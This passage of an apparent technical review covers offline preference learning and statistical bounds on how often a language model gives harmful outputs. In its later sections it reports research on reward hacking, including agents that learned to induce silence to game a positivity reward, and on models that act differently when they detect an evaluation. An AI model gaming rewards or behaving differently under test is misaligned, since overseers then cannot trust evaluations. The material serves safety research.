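where the ratio is π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). With the KL penalty alone, the ratio grows exponentially with the reward. Here, a large ratio grows only about in proportion to it. To turn DPO into χPO, a developer changes one line of code, replacing each log ratio in the loss with the ratio plus its logarithm.

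Suppose a reward model mistakenly scores H as 5 above B, with A still 1 above B. Under the KL penalty, H gets a probability of 0.068 at β = 1 and almost exactly 1 at β = 0.1. Under the combined penalty, it gets 0.004 at β = 1 and 0.038 at β = 0.1, so the same mistake has much less effect on the policy.

Neither the DPO loss nor the χPO loss constrains the probability of H unless the developer also limits the implicit rewards. The same limit restricts H much more under χPO than under DPO. For β = 1, if the implicit reward of H can be at most 5 above B's, the probability of H is at most 0.004 under χPO and 0.068 under DPO.

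Huang and colleagues describe χPO as the first practical, general-purpose offline method with a single-policy guarantee. The guarantee assumes the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that no method can have such a guarantee when preferences need not come from a reward function, as with judges whose choices form a cycle. A version of χPO that trains the model against itself still works in that setting, under a stronger coverage condition.

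### Limits in tasks with many steps

Two papers from 2026 show that a log covering the best policy is not always enough when an agent takes many steps. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) study an agent that is given a short list of candidate value functions, one of which is correct. A value function gives the reward an agent can still expect after each action. They prove that the agent may need an enormous log even when the standard assumptions about the list hold.

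In their example, the agent first chooses between two routes, one of which is slightly better at the start. Each route leads to a final choice among three actions, one of which earns the full reward. The log contains this winning action for the better route but only an action that doesn't win for the other, so on that other route the agent knows that a winning action exists but not which it is. The agent should take the better route, but the routes pass through so many intermediate states that it can't tell from a log of ordinary size which route is which. The candidate value functions are all identical on those states. An agent can therefore know the optimal value almost exactly and still not know how to act safely.

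The other result is for feedback on a whole task instead of on each step. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, give a pessimistic method for learning from such feedback. If the goal is the total reward over T steps and the log covers the best policy, the number of logged attempts the method needs grows as T⁴, so doubling the length of the task multiplies that number by 16. They prove that no method can do substantially better. Preferences between whole attempts work about as well as scores.

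However, if an attempt counts only when all T steps succeed, any method may need on the order of 2^T attempts, even with good coverage. For 30 steps, that is about a billion. A record of overall failure gives almost no clue about which step went wrong. Many tasks for AI agents have this form, since one failed step can ruin the whole job. Ren and Xie identify conditions under which learning remains feasible, so this worst-case result does not rule out every such task.

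### Other rules for unknown payoffs

Pessimism is one answer to an older question in decision theory, which is how to choose when you know only that the payoffs lie in some set. Manski (1999), in *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems*, considers this question for a planner, such as a doctor choosing treatments. The planner should discard any option that another option matches or beats in every possible case. In the medicine example with ratings, this eliminates B, because A is better whatever H is worth. It doesn't eliminate H or any policy that mixes A and H, and Manski argues that no rule for choosing among the remaining options is unambiguously correct.

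With only two possible answers, A is worth 0.7 and an unrated answer is worth an unknown amount u between 0 and 1. If the policy gives the unrated answer with probability p, its value is 0.7(1 − p) + pu.

*Maximin*, the rule behind pessimism, assumes u = 0. The value is then 0.7(1 − p), so the best choice is p = 0.

*Minimax regret* instead minimizes the most a policy could lose compared with the best choice in hindsight. If u is 1, the best choice is the unrated answer, and the regret is 0.3(1 − p). If u is 0, the best choice is A, and the regret is 0.7p. Raising p lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at p = 0.3. The regret is then at most 0.21.

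A *Bayesian* puts a probability distribution on u and maximizes the average value. Only the distribution's mean matters here: the Bayesian always answers A if it is below 0.7 and always gives the unrated answer if it is above. More ratings of A don't change beliefs about u unless the Bayesian already thinks those ratings are related to u. Manski also describes *imputation*, acting as if a convenient guess were true. RLHF does this when it treats the reward model's prediction for an unrated response as the response's actual reward.

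| Rule | How often it gives the unrated answer | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Never | 0.30 |
| Minimax regret | 30% of the time | 0.21 |
| Bayesian, expecting u = 0.5 | Never | 0.30 |
| Bayesian, expecting u = 0.8 | Always | 0.70 |
| Imputation, predicting u = 0.75 | Always | 0.70 |

Manski sees no compelling reason for or against maximin when the payoffs are fixed but unknown. Maximin makes clear sense against an opponent who picks the worst case, but no opponent chooses the missing ratings. In later work Manski has favored minimax regret because it guards against both using a bad option and missing a good one. A planner who splits a population between two treatments can also learn from the results. Liu and colleagues use a related rule for multi-step tasks. They choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over the plausible models, discounting models that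 fit poorly.

The Bayesian approach uses knowledge that the log lacks, such as how unrated answers have turned out before. Its advocates can show that it generally avoids options that another option beats in every case, and that it follows from appealing axioms about consistent choice. Manski replies that consistent choices can still lead to bad results if the starting beliefs are wrong.

Minimax regret gives an unrated answer to 30% of users when the worst possible answer is worth 0, a value that may be too high for a medical setting. If the worst answer were worth −10, the share would fall to 2.7%, and at −1,000 it would fall to 0.03%. Even then, about 300 in a million users would receive an answer that might be catastrophic. A developer who finds that unacceptable has a reason to prefer maximin, or to set a lower value for the worst case.

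### Does theory single out pessimism?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare three ways to choose among options that the log covers unequally. A pessimist picks the option with the highest lower confidence bound, a greedy learner the one with the highest average, and an optimist the one with the highest upper confidence bound. All three have the best possible worst-case regret, up to a logarithmic factor, even though optimism seems an odd choice when nobody will collect more data. This is because the worst case always involves the option with the fewest ratings, and no method can do well when the outcome depends on an option that the log barely covers.

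Pessimistic and optimistic methods perform very differently on particular problems. If the log contains many ratings of a good option and few of the bad ones, the pessimistic method picks the good option, while the optimistic method picks a bad one. If the log contains only bad options, the pessimistic method picks one of those, and the optimistic method correctly tries something else. Xiao and colleagues prove that any method that does as well as possible on one problem must do arbitrarily worse than the best method on some other problem.

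They do find a practical argument for pessimism. Optimism requires a log that covers all the bad options and none of the good ones, which is rare when there are many options. If 5 of 10 options, chosen at random, have plentiful ratings, the regret bound is lower for pessimism than for optimism at least 99.6% of the time. A log from a competent model should favor pessimism even more, since it will usually contain some good responses.

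These results are consistent with Jin and colleagues, who call pessimism optimal under a different measure of performance. Their measure divides a method's loss by the uncertainty about the best policy, so a method is allowed to lose more when the log covers that policy poorly. Xiao and colleagues show that a similar weighting justifies pessimism in their setting. Pessimism is therefore the best rule for a developer who wants to make full use of good responses in the log and is willing to miss good ones outside it.

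### Does pessimism make a model safer?

Pessimism protects against H because H is missing from the log, not because H is dangerous. Suppose the log also lacks W, a warning that the medicine can be fatal with certain heart conditions and that the user should see a doctor first. The log has no evidence about either answer, so their worst cases are identical and a pessimistic developer suppresses both. If W is the best response, pessimism has made the model less safe for some users.

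The same thing can happen with refusals, because a pessimistic method can only fall back on a safe response if the log contains one. If a log contains only helpful replies to a dangerous request, a refusal is an uncovered response, and the pessimistic choice is the best-rated helpful reply.

Someone could defend pessimism by arguing that unfamiliar responses are worse on average. This is certainly true of strings, nearly all of which are gibberish, and a Bayesian who believed it would act much like a pessimist. It is less clear for kinds of answer, such as warnings and refusals. A log may lack these only because the model that produced it was sycophantic, and a penalty based on coverage applies regardless of why they are missing.

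Pessimism also doesn't protect against harmful answers that raters like. If raters consistently prefer an answer that confidently recommends a dangerous dose to a careful one, more comparisons reduce the uncertainty about a reward that favors the dangerous answer. That answer is then well covered by the data, so its penalty is close to zero, and the learned policy is guaranteed to be nearly as good, by the raters' standards, as one that always gives the dangerous answer.

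Chen and colleagues treat bad labels as a separate problem. They give the example of malicious annotators who mark misinformation or hate speech as preferable. Their method adds an adjustable error term to each comparison and penalizes each unit of error by λ. This limits the influence of any one label on the fitted rewards, so a label that badly contradicts them has at most a fraction λ of its usual influence. This helps when a few bad labels conflict with many good ones. If most judges preferred the dangerous answer, the method instead discounts the labels from judges who objected to it, because those are the labels that conflict with the fitted rewards.

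## How tightly can offline data bound the rate of rare harmful outputs?

Pessimism protects a policy's average reward, but an average can stay high while one answer in 10,000 is harmful. At a million queries a day, that would be 100 harmful answers. To bound this rate from logged data alone, a developer needs to know how often the logging policy gives harmful answers and how much more often the trained policy might give them.

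### What a clean log shows

Suppose judges check n randomly chosen responses from the logging policy and find no harmful ones. If the policy's true rate of harmful responses is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 10,000 clean responses, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million clean responses.

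This limit assumes that the judges catch every harmful response and that the responses are independent. If the judges catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. Now suppose the log holds four responses to each of 2,500 prompts, and some prompts always lead to harm while the rest never do. The log then has only 2,500 independent observations, and the limit rises to 12 in 10,000.

The limit applies only to the policy that generated the responses. If the log comes from other models, as it does for EngGPT2, the limit doesn't cover how often the developers' own starting model gives harmful answers. The next step assumes that the reference policy generated the log.

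### From the reference policy to the trained one

Training can make a rare output common, so a bound on the trained policy's rate also needs a limit on how far training moved the policy. Let δ be the probability of a harmful output under the reference policy and p its probability under the trained one. We can sort all outputs into two groups, harmful and harmless. Grouping outputs never increases the divergence between two policies, so any limit on the full divergence also applies to the two groups. This gives one bound for each way of measuring the distance:

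If no density ratio exceeds c: p ≤ c · δ

If the χ² divergence is at most K: p ≤ δ + √(K · δ · (1 − δ))

If the KL divergence is at most K: p · log(p/δ) + (1 − p) · log[(1 − p)/(1 − δ)] ≤ K

Here χ² is defined without the factor of one half that Huang and colleagues use. The KL condition has no simple solution for p but is easy to solve numerically. KL divergence is measured in *nats* when the logarithms are natural.

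| Limit on the trained policy | Highest p if δ is 3 in 10,000 | Highest p if δ is one in a million | Highest p if δ is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 100 | 3% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| χ² divergence at most 10 | 5.5% | 0.32% | 0.01% |
| KL divergence at most 0.01 nats | 0.52% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| KL divergence at most 1 nat | 18% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| KL divergence at most 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 52% |

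The column for 3 in 10,000 shows what a developer can conclude from 10,000 clean responses. They limit the reference policy's harmful rate to about 3 in 10,000, so a new policy that makes no output more than 100 times as likely as the reference policy does could still give harmful answers up to 3% of the time. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to show that the reference policy's rate is at most one in a million, which takes three million clean responses.

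The columns also show that a safer starting model tightens some bounds much more than others. When the reference probability falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the density-ratio bound falls by a factor of 1,000, the χ² bound by a factor of about 32, and the 1-nat KL bound by less than half. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that, for a fixed budget and a small reference probability δ, the highest possible probability shrinks like √δ under χ² but only like 1/log(1/δ) under KL.

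### Why a KL budget allows so much

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the trained policy's responses. If an output goes from one in a million to 9.5%, its density ratio is about 95,000, and the logarithm of that is 11.5. But the policy gives this output in only 9.5% of its responses, so it adds 1.1 nats to the average. The other responses become slightly rarer, which lowers the average by 0.1. The χ² divergence uses the squared ratio instead of its logarithm, and for the same policy it is about 9,000.

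Averaging over prompts hides even more, because a policy with an average budget of 0.01 nats per prompt could move by 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand and not at all on the others.

In practice, KL divergences are often much larger than these budgets. At 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million, a policy could always give an output that its reference policy gives one time in a million. The summarization models that Song and colleagues trained ended up 27 to 69 nats from their reference policies. The guaranteed limit for RLHF is 2R/β, which Yang and colleagues also use. It equals 100 nats when scores lie between −5 and 5 and β is 0.1.

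The policy that reaches the KL bound moves probability to the harmful output and leaves the relative probabilities of all other outputs unchanged. RLHF produces exactly this policy if the reward model scores the harmful output above all the others and scores the others equally. With β = 0.1, a score 1.16 higher is enough to raise the harmful output's probability from one in a million to 9.5%. If the reward model instead scores the harmful output no higher than the average score of the reference policy's responses, the optimal policy produces it no more often than the reference policy does.

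*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when reward models occasionally make enormous errors. Suppose a reward model scores a useless one-in-a-million output 1,000 points too high. A policy can raise its average score by about 1.6 by giving that output 0.16% of the time, with a KL divergence from the starting model of 0.01 nats. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with size, some policies earn arbitrarily high rewards while being no more useful than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues also measured the errors of existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails. The KL penalty works better in that case, but they warn that future reward sources could be different.

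### When the reference policy is an imitation

A reference policy usually imitates people, and developers may trust the people more than the imitation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the imitation but still be far from the people. Suppose no doctor would ever give H, but a model trained on doctors' answers gives H once in 1,000 tries because it had too little data to rule H out. A trained policy identical to that model has a KL divergence of zero from the model and infinity from the doctors.

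More examples from doctors would help in familiar situations, but the main theorem of Cohen and colleagues is about situations that never came up in the examples. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator that gives weight to every computable explanation of the data, with more weight on those with short programs. One such explanation is that people behave normally until some new event occurs and then do whatever earns the most reward. This fits all the past data as well as the true explanation does, and its program is only slightly longer, so the imitator has to give it some weight. A reward-seeking policy can therefore wait for the event and then maximize reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays limited. That limit depends on the extra length of the program, not on the number of examples.

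To test whether real models have a similar loophole, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the reference policy. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, and the total KL budget for a conversation was 10 or 20 nats.

The agents learned to stay silent because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral, which earns half of the maximum reward, and the student tends to stay silent when the teacher does. Most of the KL divergence came at the beginning, when the agent switched to silence. After a few empty turns, the reference model also assigned high probability to more of them, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. GPT-3.5 chose the original model's conversations over those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time, and over those of the 20-nat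 agents 89% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behavior that the reference model would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. They also say developers should track the total KL divergence rather than the amount per token. Over 256 tokens, 10 nats is only 0.04 per token, which sounds strict. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without raising the total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat ones.

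One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people it imitates gives it. It uses the remaining probability to request help from a person. If the true model is among the plausible ones, any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the people, and the imitator gives zero probability to any action they would never take. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model, and it might request help often.

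No one seems to have published a direct reply. The theorem is about an idealized predictor, and the experiment used one older model with a crude reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment tests only part of their argument, because silence is a simple behavior, but not because it maximizes reward. The experiment does show that an actual policy can do something its reference model rarely did while staying within a modest KL budget.

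### Enforcing a limit on the density ratio

The density ratio gives the most useful bound for very rare outputs, so a developer might want to limit it directly. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this while the model is in use. The system draws a response from the trained policy and divides its probability under that policy by its probability under a safe reference policy. If this ratio is below a cap c, the system accepts the response. Otherwise it accepts with probability c divided by the ratio, and draws again if it rejects.

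Suppose training raised the probability of a harmful output from one in a million to 50%, and c is 100. The ratio of the trained probability to the reference probability is 500,000, so the system accepts the output once in every 5,000 times it is drafted. If the system accepts all other responses, the final probability of the harmful output is about 2 in 10,000. This is 200 times the reference probability rather than 100 times, because the system rejects about half of all drafts, which doubles the share of each response that remains.

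Prinster and colleagues choose the cap by reweighting the safe policy's own data to estimate the harm rate at each possible cap. They raise the cap until this estimate, plus an allowance for one unseen worst-case response, reaches the user's tolerance. If none of the n samples is harmful, the allowance for a cap of c is roughly c/(n + c). With 10,000 such samples and a tolerance for harm in 1% of responses, the cap can be about 100. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, it can be only about 1, which leaves the policy no room to differ from the safe one.

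In one test, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated molecule-design problem, and the researchers repeatedly updated it with DPO. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon violated the constraints. The cap kept violations near the chosen level, and a moderate cap led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The guarantee has an error term that depends on how much the chosen cap changes when one data point changes. It also holds on average over prompts, so it can fail if the mix of prompts shifts.

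For ordinary chat models, a cap of 100 on the probability ratio would be very strict. The log of 100 is 4.6, while a policy at a KL divergence of 27 nats gives responses whose log ratios average 27, which corresponds to a ratio of about 500 billion. Much of that divergence may come from harmless changes in style that add up over many tokens, but a cap on whole responses restricts those changes along with harmful ones.

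Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) describe a related method that compares several models in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. The method draws a response from one of k models at random and tends to reject it if the other models would be much less likely to write it. After R rejections, the system declines to answer. They prove that the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, whichever those are. For example, if s is 2, R is 10, and two of three models each give a harmful output once in a million tries, the combined system gives one at most once in 100,000 tries, even if the third model is malicious.

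This holds for every prompt and every definition of harm, but someone still has to show that the models assumed to be safe are safe. Kalai and colleagues also warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and then the system will often decline to answer.

### What filtering removes from a log

Developers may delete harmful responses from a log before training. This invalidates the 3/n limit, because filtering is then the reason the log has no harmful responses. If developers start with 10,005 responses and remove 5 harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on the logging policy's rate is about 1 in 1,000. Someone who sees only the remaining 10,000 would calculate a limit of 3 in 10,000.

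Filtering also removes the comparisons that mark harmful responses as bad. In the medicine example, suppose the log includes comparisons of B with H, and B wins 95% of them. With β = 1, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss gives H a probability of 0.000026, down from 0.001. If the developers delete every pair that contains H, only the comparisons of A with B remain, and the probability of H can again be anything from 0 to just below 1. A reward model trained on the filtered log also lacks this evidence. But the reference policy can still produce H, because filtering the log does not change that policy.

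*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) notes that keeping a reinforcement learning policy close to offline data does not make it safe, since standard methods neither assume that the data exclude unsafe states nor guarantee that the policy avoids them. The paper's method learns from a behavior policy that acts only within a known safe set. Filtering a log does not create such a set for a language model that gives every string some probability.

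Whether filtering helps depends on the training method. It works well if the model simply learns to imitate the responses that pass the filter. With exact imitation,

new probability = old probability × (chance that this response passes) / (overall pass rate).

If a model exactly imitates the responses that pass a filter, the probability of any harmful response that never passes drops to zero. No response can become more than 1/(pass rate) times as likely, so if half of all responses pass, the density ratio is at most 2. At that pass rate, if the filter mistakenly passes 1% of harmful responses, their total probability still falls to 2% of its earlier value. Russo proves that exact imitation of successful responses never lowers the success rate, although the improvement can be tiny. A real network only approximates exact imitation, and most of the analysis ignores the approximation error.

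Pessimistic methods also suppress responses deleted from the log, but DPO does not. With DPO, it is therefore safer to keep harmful responses in the log as the rejected responses in comparisons.

### Counting harmful outputs from the trained model

A developer who can sample from the trained model doesn't need any of these bounds, because the 3/n limit then applies to that model directly. After 10,000 clean responses, its rate of harmful outputs is at most 0.03% with 95% confidence. If the clean responses came from the reference policy instead, and the density ratio could reach 100, the limit would be 3%. Samples from the trained model are new evidence that no analysis of the log could have provided.

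Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five models on 313 harmful requests that were not worded to get around the models' safeguards. They first used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and so gives one fixed answer. They then drew 10,000 random answers to each request. A judge model classified the answers as harmful or not.

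| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is a share of requests. The share of answers that are harmful could be far smaller, because even a request that leads to harm once in 10,000 tries will probably count. The order of the models can also change with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

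With this many samples, a judge that wrongly flags just one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce a hit on 63% of requests through its mistakes alone. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the actual judge is better than that. Even if all of Olmo-3-7B's hits were mistakes, the judge's error rate would be about 2 in 100,000, which would explain only 18 of the 74 points for Llama-3.1-8B. This assumes that the judge is equally reliable on both models' answers, which it may not be.

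Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample from a modified, less safe version of the model and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the modified one.

Suppose the real model gives harmful answers once in 10,000 tries and the modified one gives them 20% of the time. In 500 samples from each, we would probably see no harmful answers from the real model and about 100 from the modified one. Those 100 would have an average weight of 0.0005, so the estimated rate for the real model would be 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

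This weighting fails on a log with missing responses, but it works here because the researchers can choose a sampling model that produces the responses they are looking for. If the modified model's harmful answers differ in kind from the real model's, the same problem returns and the estimate will usually be too low.

The comparison with ordinary sampling also can't confirm the smallest estimates. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of harm is about 5 in a trillion, but 10,000 harmless samples show only that it is below 3 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues excluded requests from the comparison if ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on a closed model.

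### Forecasting beyond the test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* predicts the risk of a large deployment from the most dangerous queries in a small test. It estimates each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds with the behavior in question. This probability is more informative than a single answer, because two queries that both lead to a refusal may have very different chances of producing harm.

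They find that the highest elicitation probability tends to grow predictably with the number of queries. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, then −log Q(n) tends to follow a power law, shrinking by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. The negative logarithm has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each of the next two tenfold increases in n, one query in 100,000 will have an elicitation probability above about 1.7%.

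The researchers fit this curve to the ten highest values in a test of 100 to 1,000 queries, and used it to predict the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation to measure but doesn't include other wordings. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

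They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across all queries, and found that it can be high even when no single query is very risky.

These forecasts go further than the 3/n limit because they assume that the pattern in the ten highest values continues. The largest extrapolation the researchers checked was about three orders of magnitude. The forecasts also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which attackers who adapt to the model could make false at any scale.

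### Prompts nobody logged

Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. These small changes often shifted the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. Testing a single wording therefore gives little evidence of how the model will respond to other wordings of the same request.

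The transfer bounds have the same weakness, because they assume that users send the same mix of prompts as the log contains. If no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the log, the bound on the harm rate rises by at most a factor of ten. But if 1% of users' prompts are of a kind missing from the log, the model could respond harmfully to all of them. A bound of 1 in 10,000 on the other 99% then gives an overall bound of just over 1%.

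A model might also behave differently when the prompt suggests it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls the resulting problem *normative indistinguishability*, where two models behave identically in every test but only one behaves well elsewhere. The main theorem shows that no finite behavioral test can tell such models apart. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the models differ only outside the test, so the practical question is how likely training is to produce a model that behaves badly outside the tests.

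A simulation shows how much failure rates in testing and in use can differ. An agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. Guardrails always surround the safe bridge in the test layouts, but are present only half the time in use. One agent always tries to avoid the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%, so the second looked slightly safer. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

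Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model to give one label when the system prompt indicated an evaluation and another when it indicated real use. The model chose the right label every time on new user prompts, but only 16% of the time when the system prompts were paraphrased, mainly because it often failed to produce a valid label. Santos-Grueiro used harmless labels and trained the switch on purpose, so the experiment shows that a model can learn such a switch but not how often one arises by accident.

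Making tests look more like real use helps, because a model can change its behavior only in response to differences it can detect. Let I be the information, in nats, that the model's input gives about whether it is in a test. The probability of any behavior can then differ between testing and use by at most √(2I). This bound can be useful for common behaviors. If I is 0.005 nats, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. But to guarantee that the rate of a harmful behavior is at most 1 in 10,000 higher in use than in testing, the information must be at most 5 billionths of a nat.

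## Which new data would narrow the bounds?

How much new feedback narrows a bound depends more on which responses the judges see than on how many labels they give. The options below for collecting feedback are ordered from least to most informative about an uncovered response such as H.

| New data | What it identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More responses from the logging policy | The same rewards as before, with less sampling error | Anything much rarer than one in the new sample size |
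| Ratings of the trained policy's responses | How good the trained policy is now | Responses it rarely gives |
| Deliberately randomized responses | The value of any policy whose responses the randomization reaches | Responses it doesn't reach |
| Comparisons that link H to other responses | The reward gap between H and those responses | Dangerous answers nobody thought to include |

Collecting ten times as many responses from the logging policy would cut the sampling error by a factor of about three, and the data would start to include responses ten times rarer than before. This would do little to narrow the bounds for a policy that often gives answers the logging policy almost never gives.

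### Rating the trained policy's own responses

If judges rate the trained policy's own responses, the new log covers whatever that policy commonly does. If the developer knows which policy to evaluate but nothing about the rewards, such a log also gives importance weighting the smallest worst-case error of any log that covers the policy, as Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) prove in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*.

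Developers can also train on these ratings and repeat the process. In on-policy DPO, the current model writes two responses to each prompt, a judge picks one, and a DPO update produces the model for the next round. (HyPO also samples from the current model, but nobody rates those samples.) *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why on-policy DPO can beat training on a fixed log.

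They start with a limit on every purely offline method. Suppose a method learns from n comparisons of responses drawn from the starting policy. In the worst case, for large n, its error satisfies

KL(best policy ‖ learned policy) ≥ a constant × C/n,

where C measures how poorly the starting policy covers the best one. C can grow exponentially with the distance between the two policies. The proof uses a starting policy that gives some responses very little probability, although the best policy gives all of them about the same. Most comparisons then provide no information about the rare responses, and no clever analysis can make up for that.

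On-policy training improves coverage as it goes. Let r be the distance between the current policy's parameters and the best policy's. Leaving out constants, one round with n comparisons gives

(new distance)² ≈ C(r)/n.

A smaller distance means better coverage, so the next n comparisons are more informative. With C(r) = e^(2r), the crudest bound on coverage, and 10,000 comparisons a round, a policy that starts at distance 3 moves to 0.20, then 0.012, then 0.010. Collecting all 30,000 comparisons on the starting policy's responses would leave it at about 0.12. The theorem's constants are large, so these figures only illustrate the pattern.

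To reach a small error ε, an offline method needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε), where R is the starting distance. Both need about C comparisons before they learn much, because their first batch comes from the same starting policy.

Kim and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a reward model as the judge. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

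| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three passes over the data | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% |

On-policy DPO's advantage appeared only in the second round, as expected from the theory. Offline DPO remained ahead on some other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers (57.2% against 55.5%). In a summarization test with Pythia 1.4B, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while offline DPO stopped improving early and then got slightly worse. That comparison is somewhat biased toward on-policy DPO, which received fresh labels every round while offline DPO reused the labels from the first.

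Repeated rounds can also hurt performance. REBEL, a related method, measures its KL penalty from the previous round's model instead of the original one. With a fixed β, K rounds have the same effect as dividing β by K, so the policy drifts toward whatever the reward model scores highest. REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in round three and fell to 42.9% by round five.

### What repeated rounds miss

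A policy that never gives H collects no ratings of H, however many rounds it runs. Suppose 1,000 prompts ask the medicine question and the model answers each one twice. If the probability of H is one in a thousand, there is an 86% chance that at least one of the 2,000 answers is H. If it is one in a million, the chance is 0.2%.

Training can then make H harder to find. In the earlier calculation with separate scores, training on A and B alone lowered the probability of H to 0.00081 at β = 1 and to 0.000011 at β = 0.1. A second round of 2,000 answers would have an 80% chance of including H at β = 1, but only a 2% chance at β = 0.1.

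On-policy collection works much better if training makes H common. When the network learned to favor confident answers, the probability of H rose to 0.97 at β = 0.1. Almost every answer in the next round would then be H, and competent judges would reject it. On-policy collection therefore corrects frequent mistakes quickly, but it can leave a one-in-a-million answer unrated indefinitely. If the judge is a reward model that scores H too highly, each new round will instead reinforce the mistake.

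To reduce the dependence on coverage, Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of the data from the current policy and half from a fixed design, chosen so that the responses vary in every direction the features allow. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on C. The guarantee assumes that rewards are linear in known features. The developer must also be able to compute the design over all prompts and possible responses and produce every response in it.

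### Randomizing on purpose

A simpler way to collect unusual responses is to draw some from a more varied model. Suppose a system draws 95% of its responses from the usual model and 5% from one that gives H 20% of the time. The probability of H in the log rises from 0.001 to about 0.011. For a target policy that gives H 20% of the time, the importance weight on H falls from 200 to 18, which makes the estimate much less noisy. The developer knows these probabilities, having set them.

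How much to randomize depends on what the developer already knows. Douglas and colleagues prove that choosing uniformly among all actions minimizes the worst-case error for someone who knows neither the target policy nor the rewards. But uniform choice can be very wasteful. In a simulation with 10,000 items to recommend, 1,000 observations from a policy that favored promising items gave the same accuracy as 100,000 from uniform choice. For text, uniform choice would produce almost entirely gibberish.

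If the developer knows the target policy and roughly how often each response leads to the outcome of interest, the best logging probability is proportional to

π(y|x) · √(probability of the outcome after y).

The best log depends on the outcome being measured. If the outcome is user satisfaction, the formula gives H almost no probability, because H rarely satisfies anyone. Now suppose the outcome is harm, and the target policy gives A 80% of the time, B 19.9% and H 0.1%. If A and B each harm one user in 10,000 and H harms everyone who receives it, H would make up 9% of the best log, about 90 times its share under the target policy.

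No responsible developer would send H to 9% of users, but the developer can send the randomized responses to paid judges and keep giving users the ordinary ones.

### What the log has to keep

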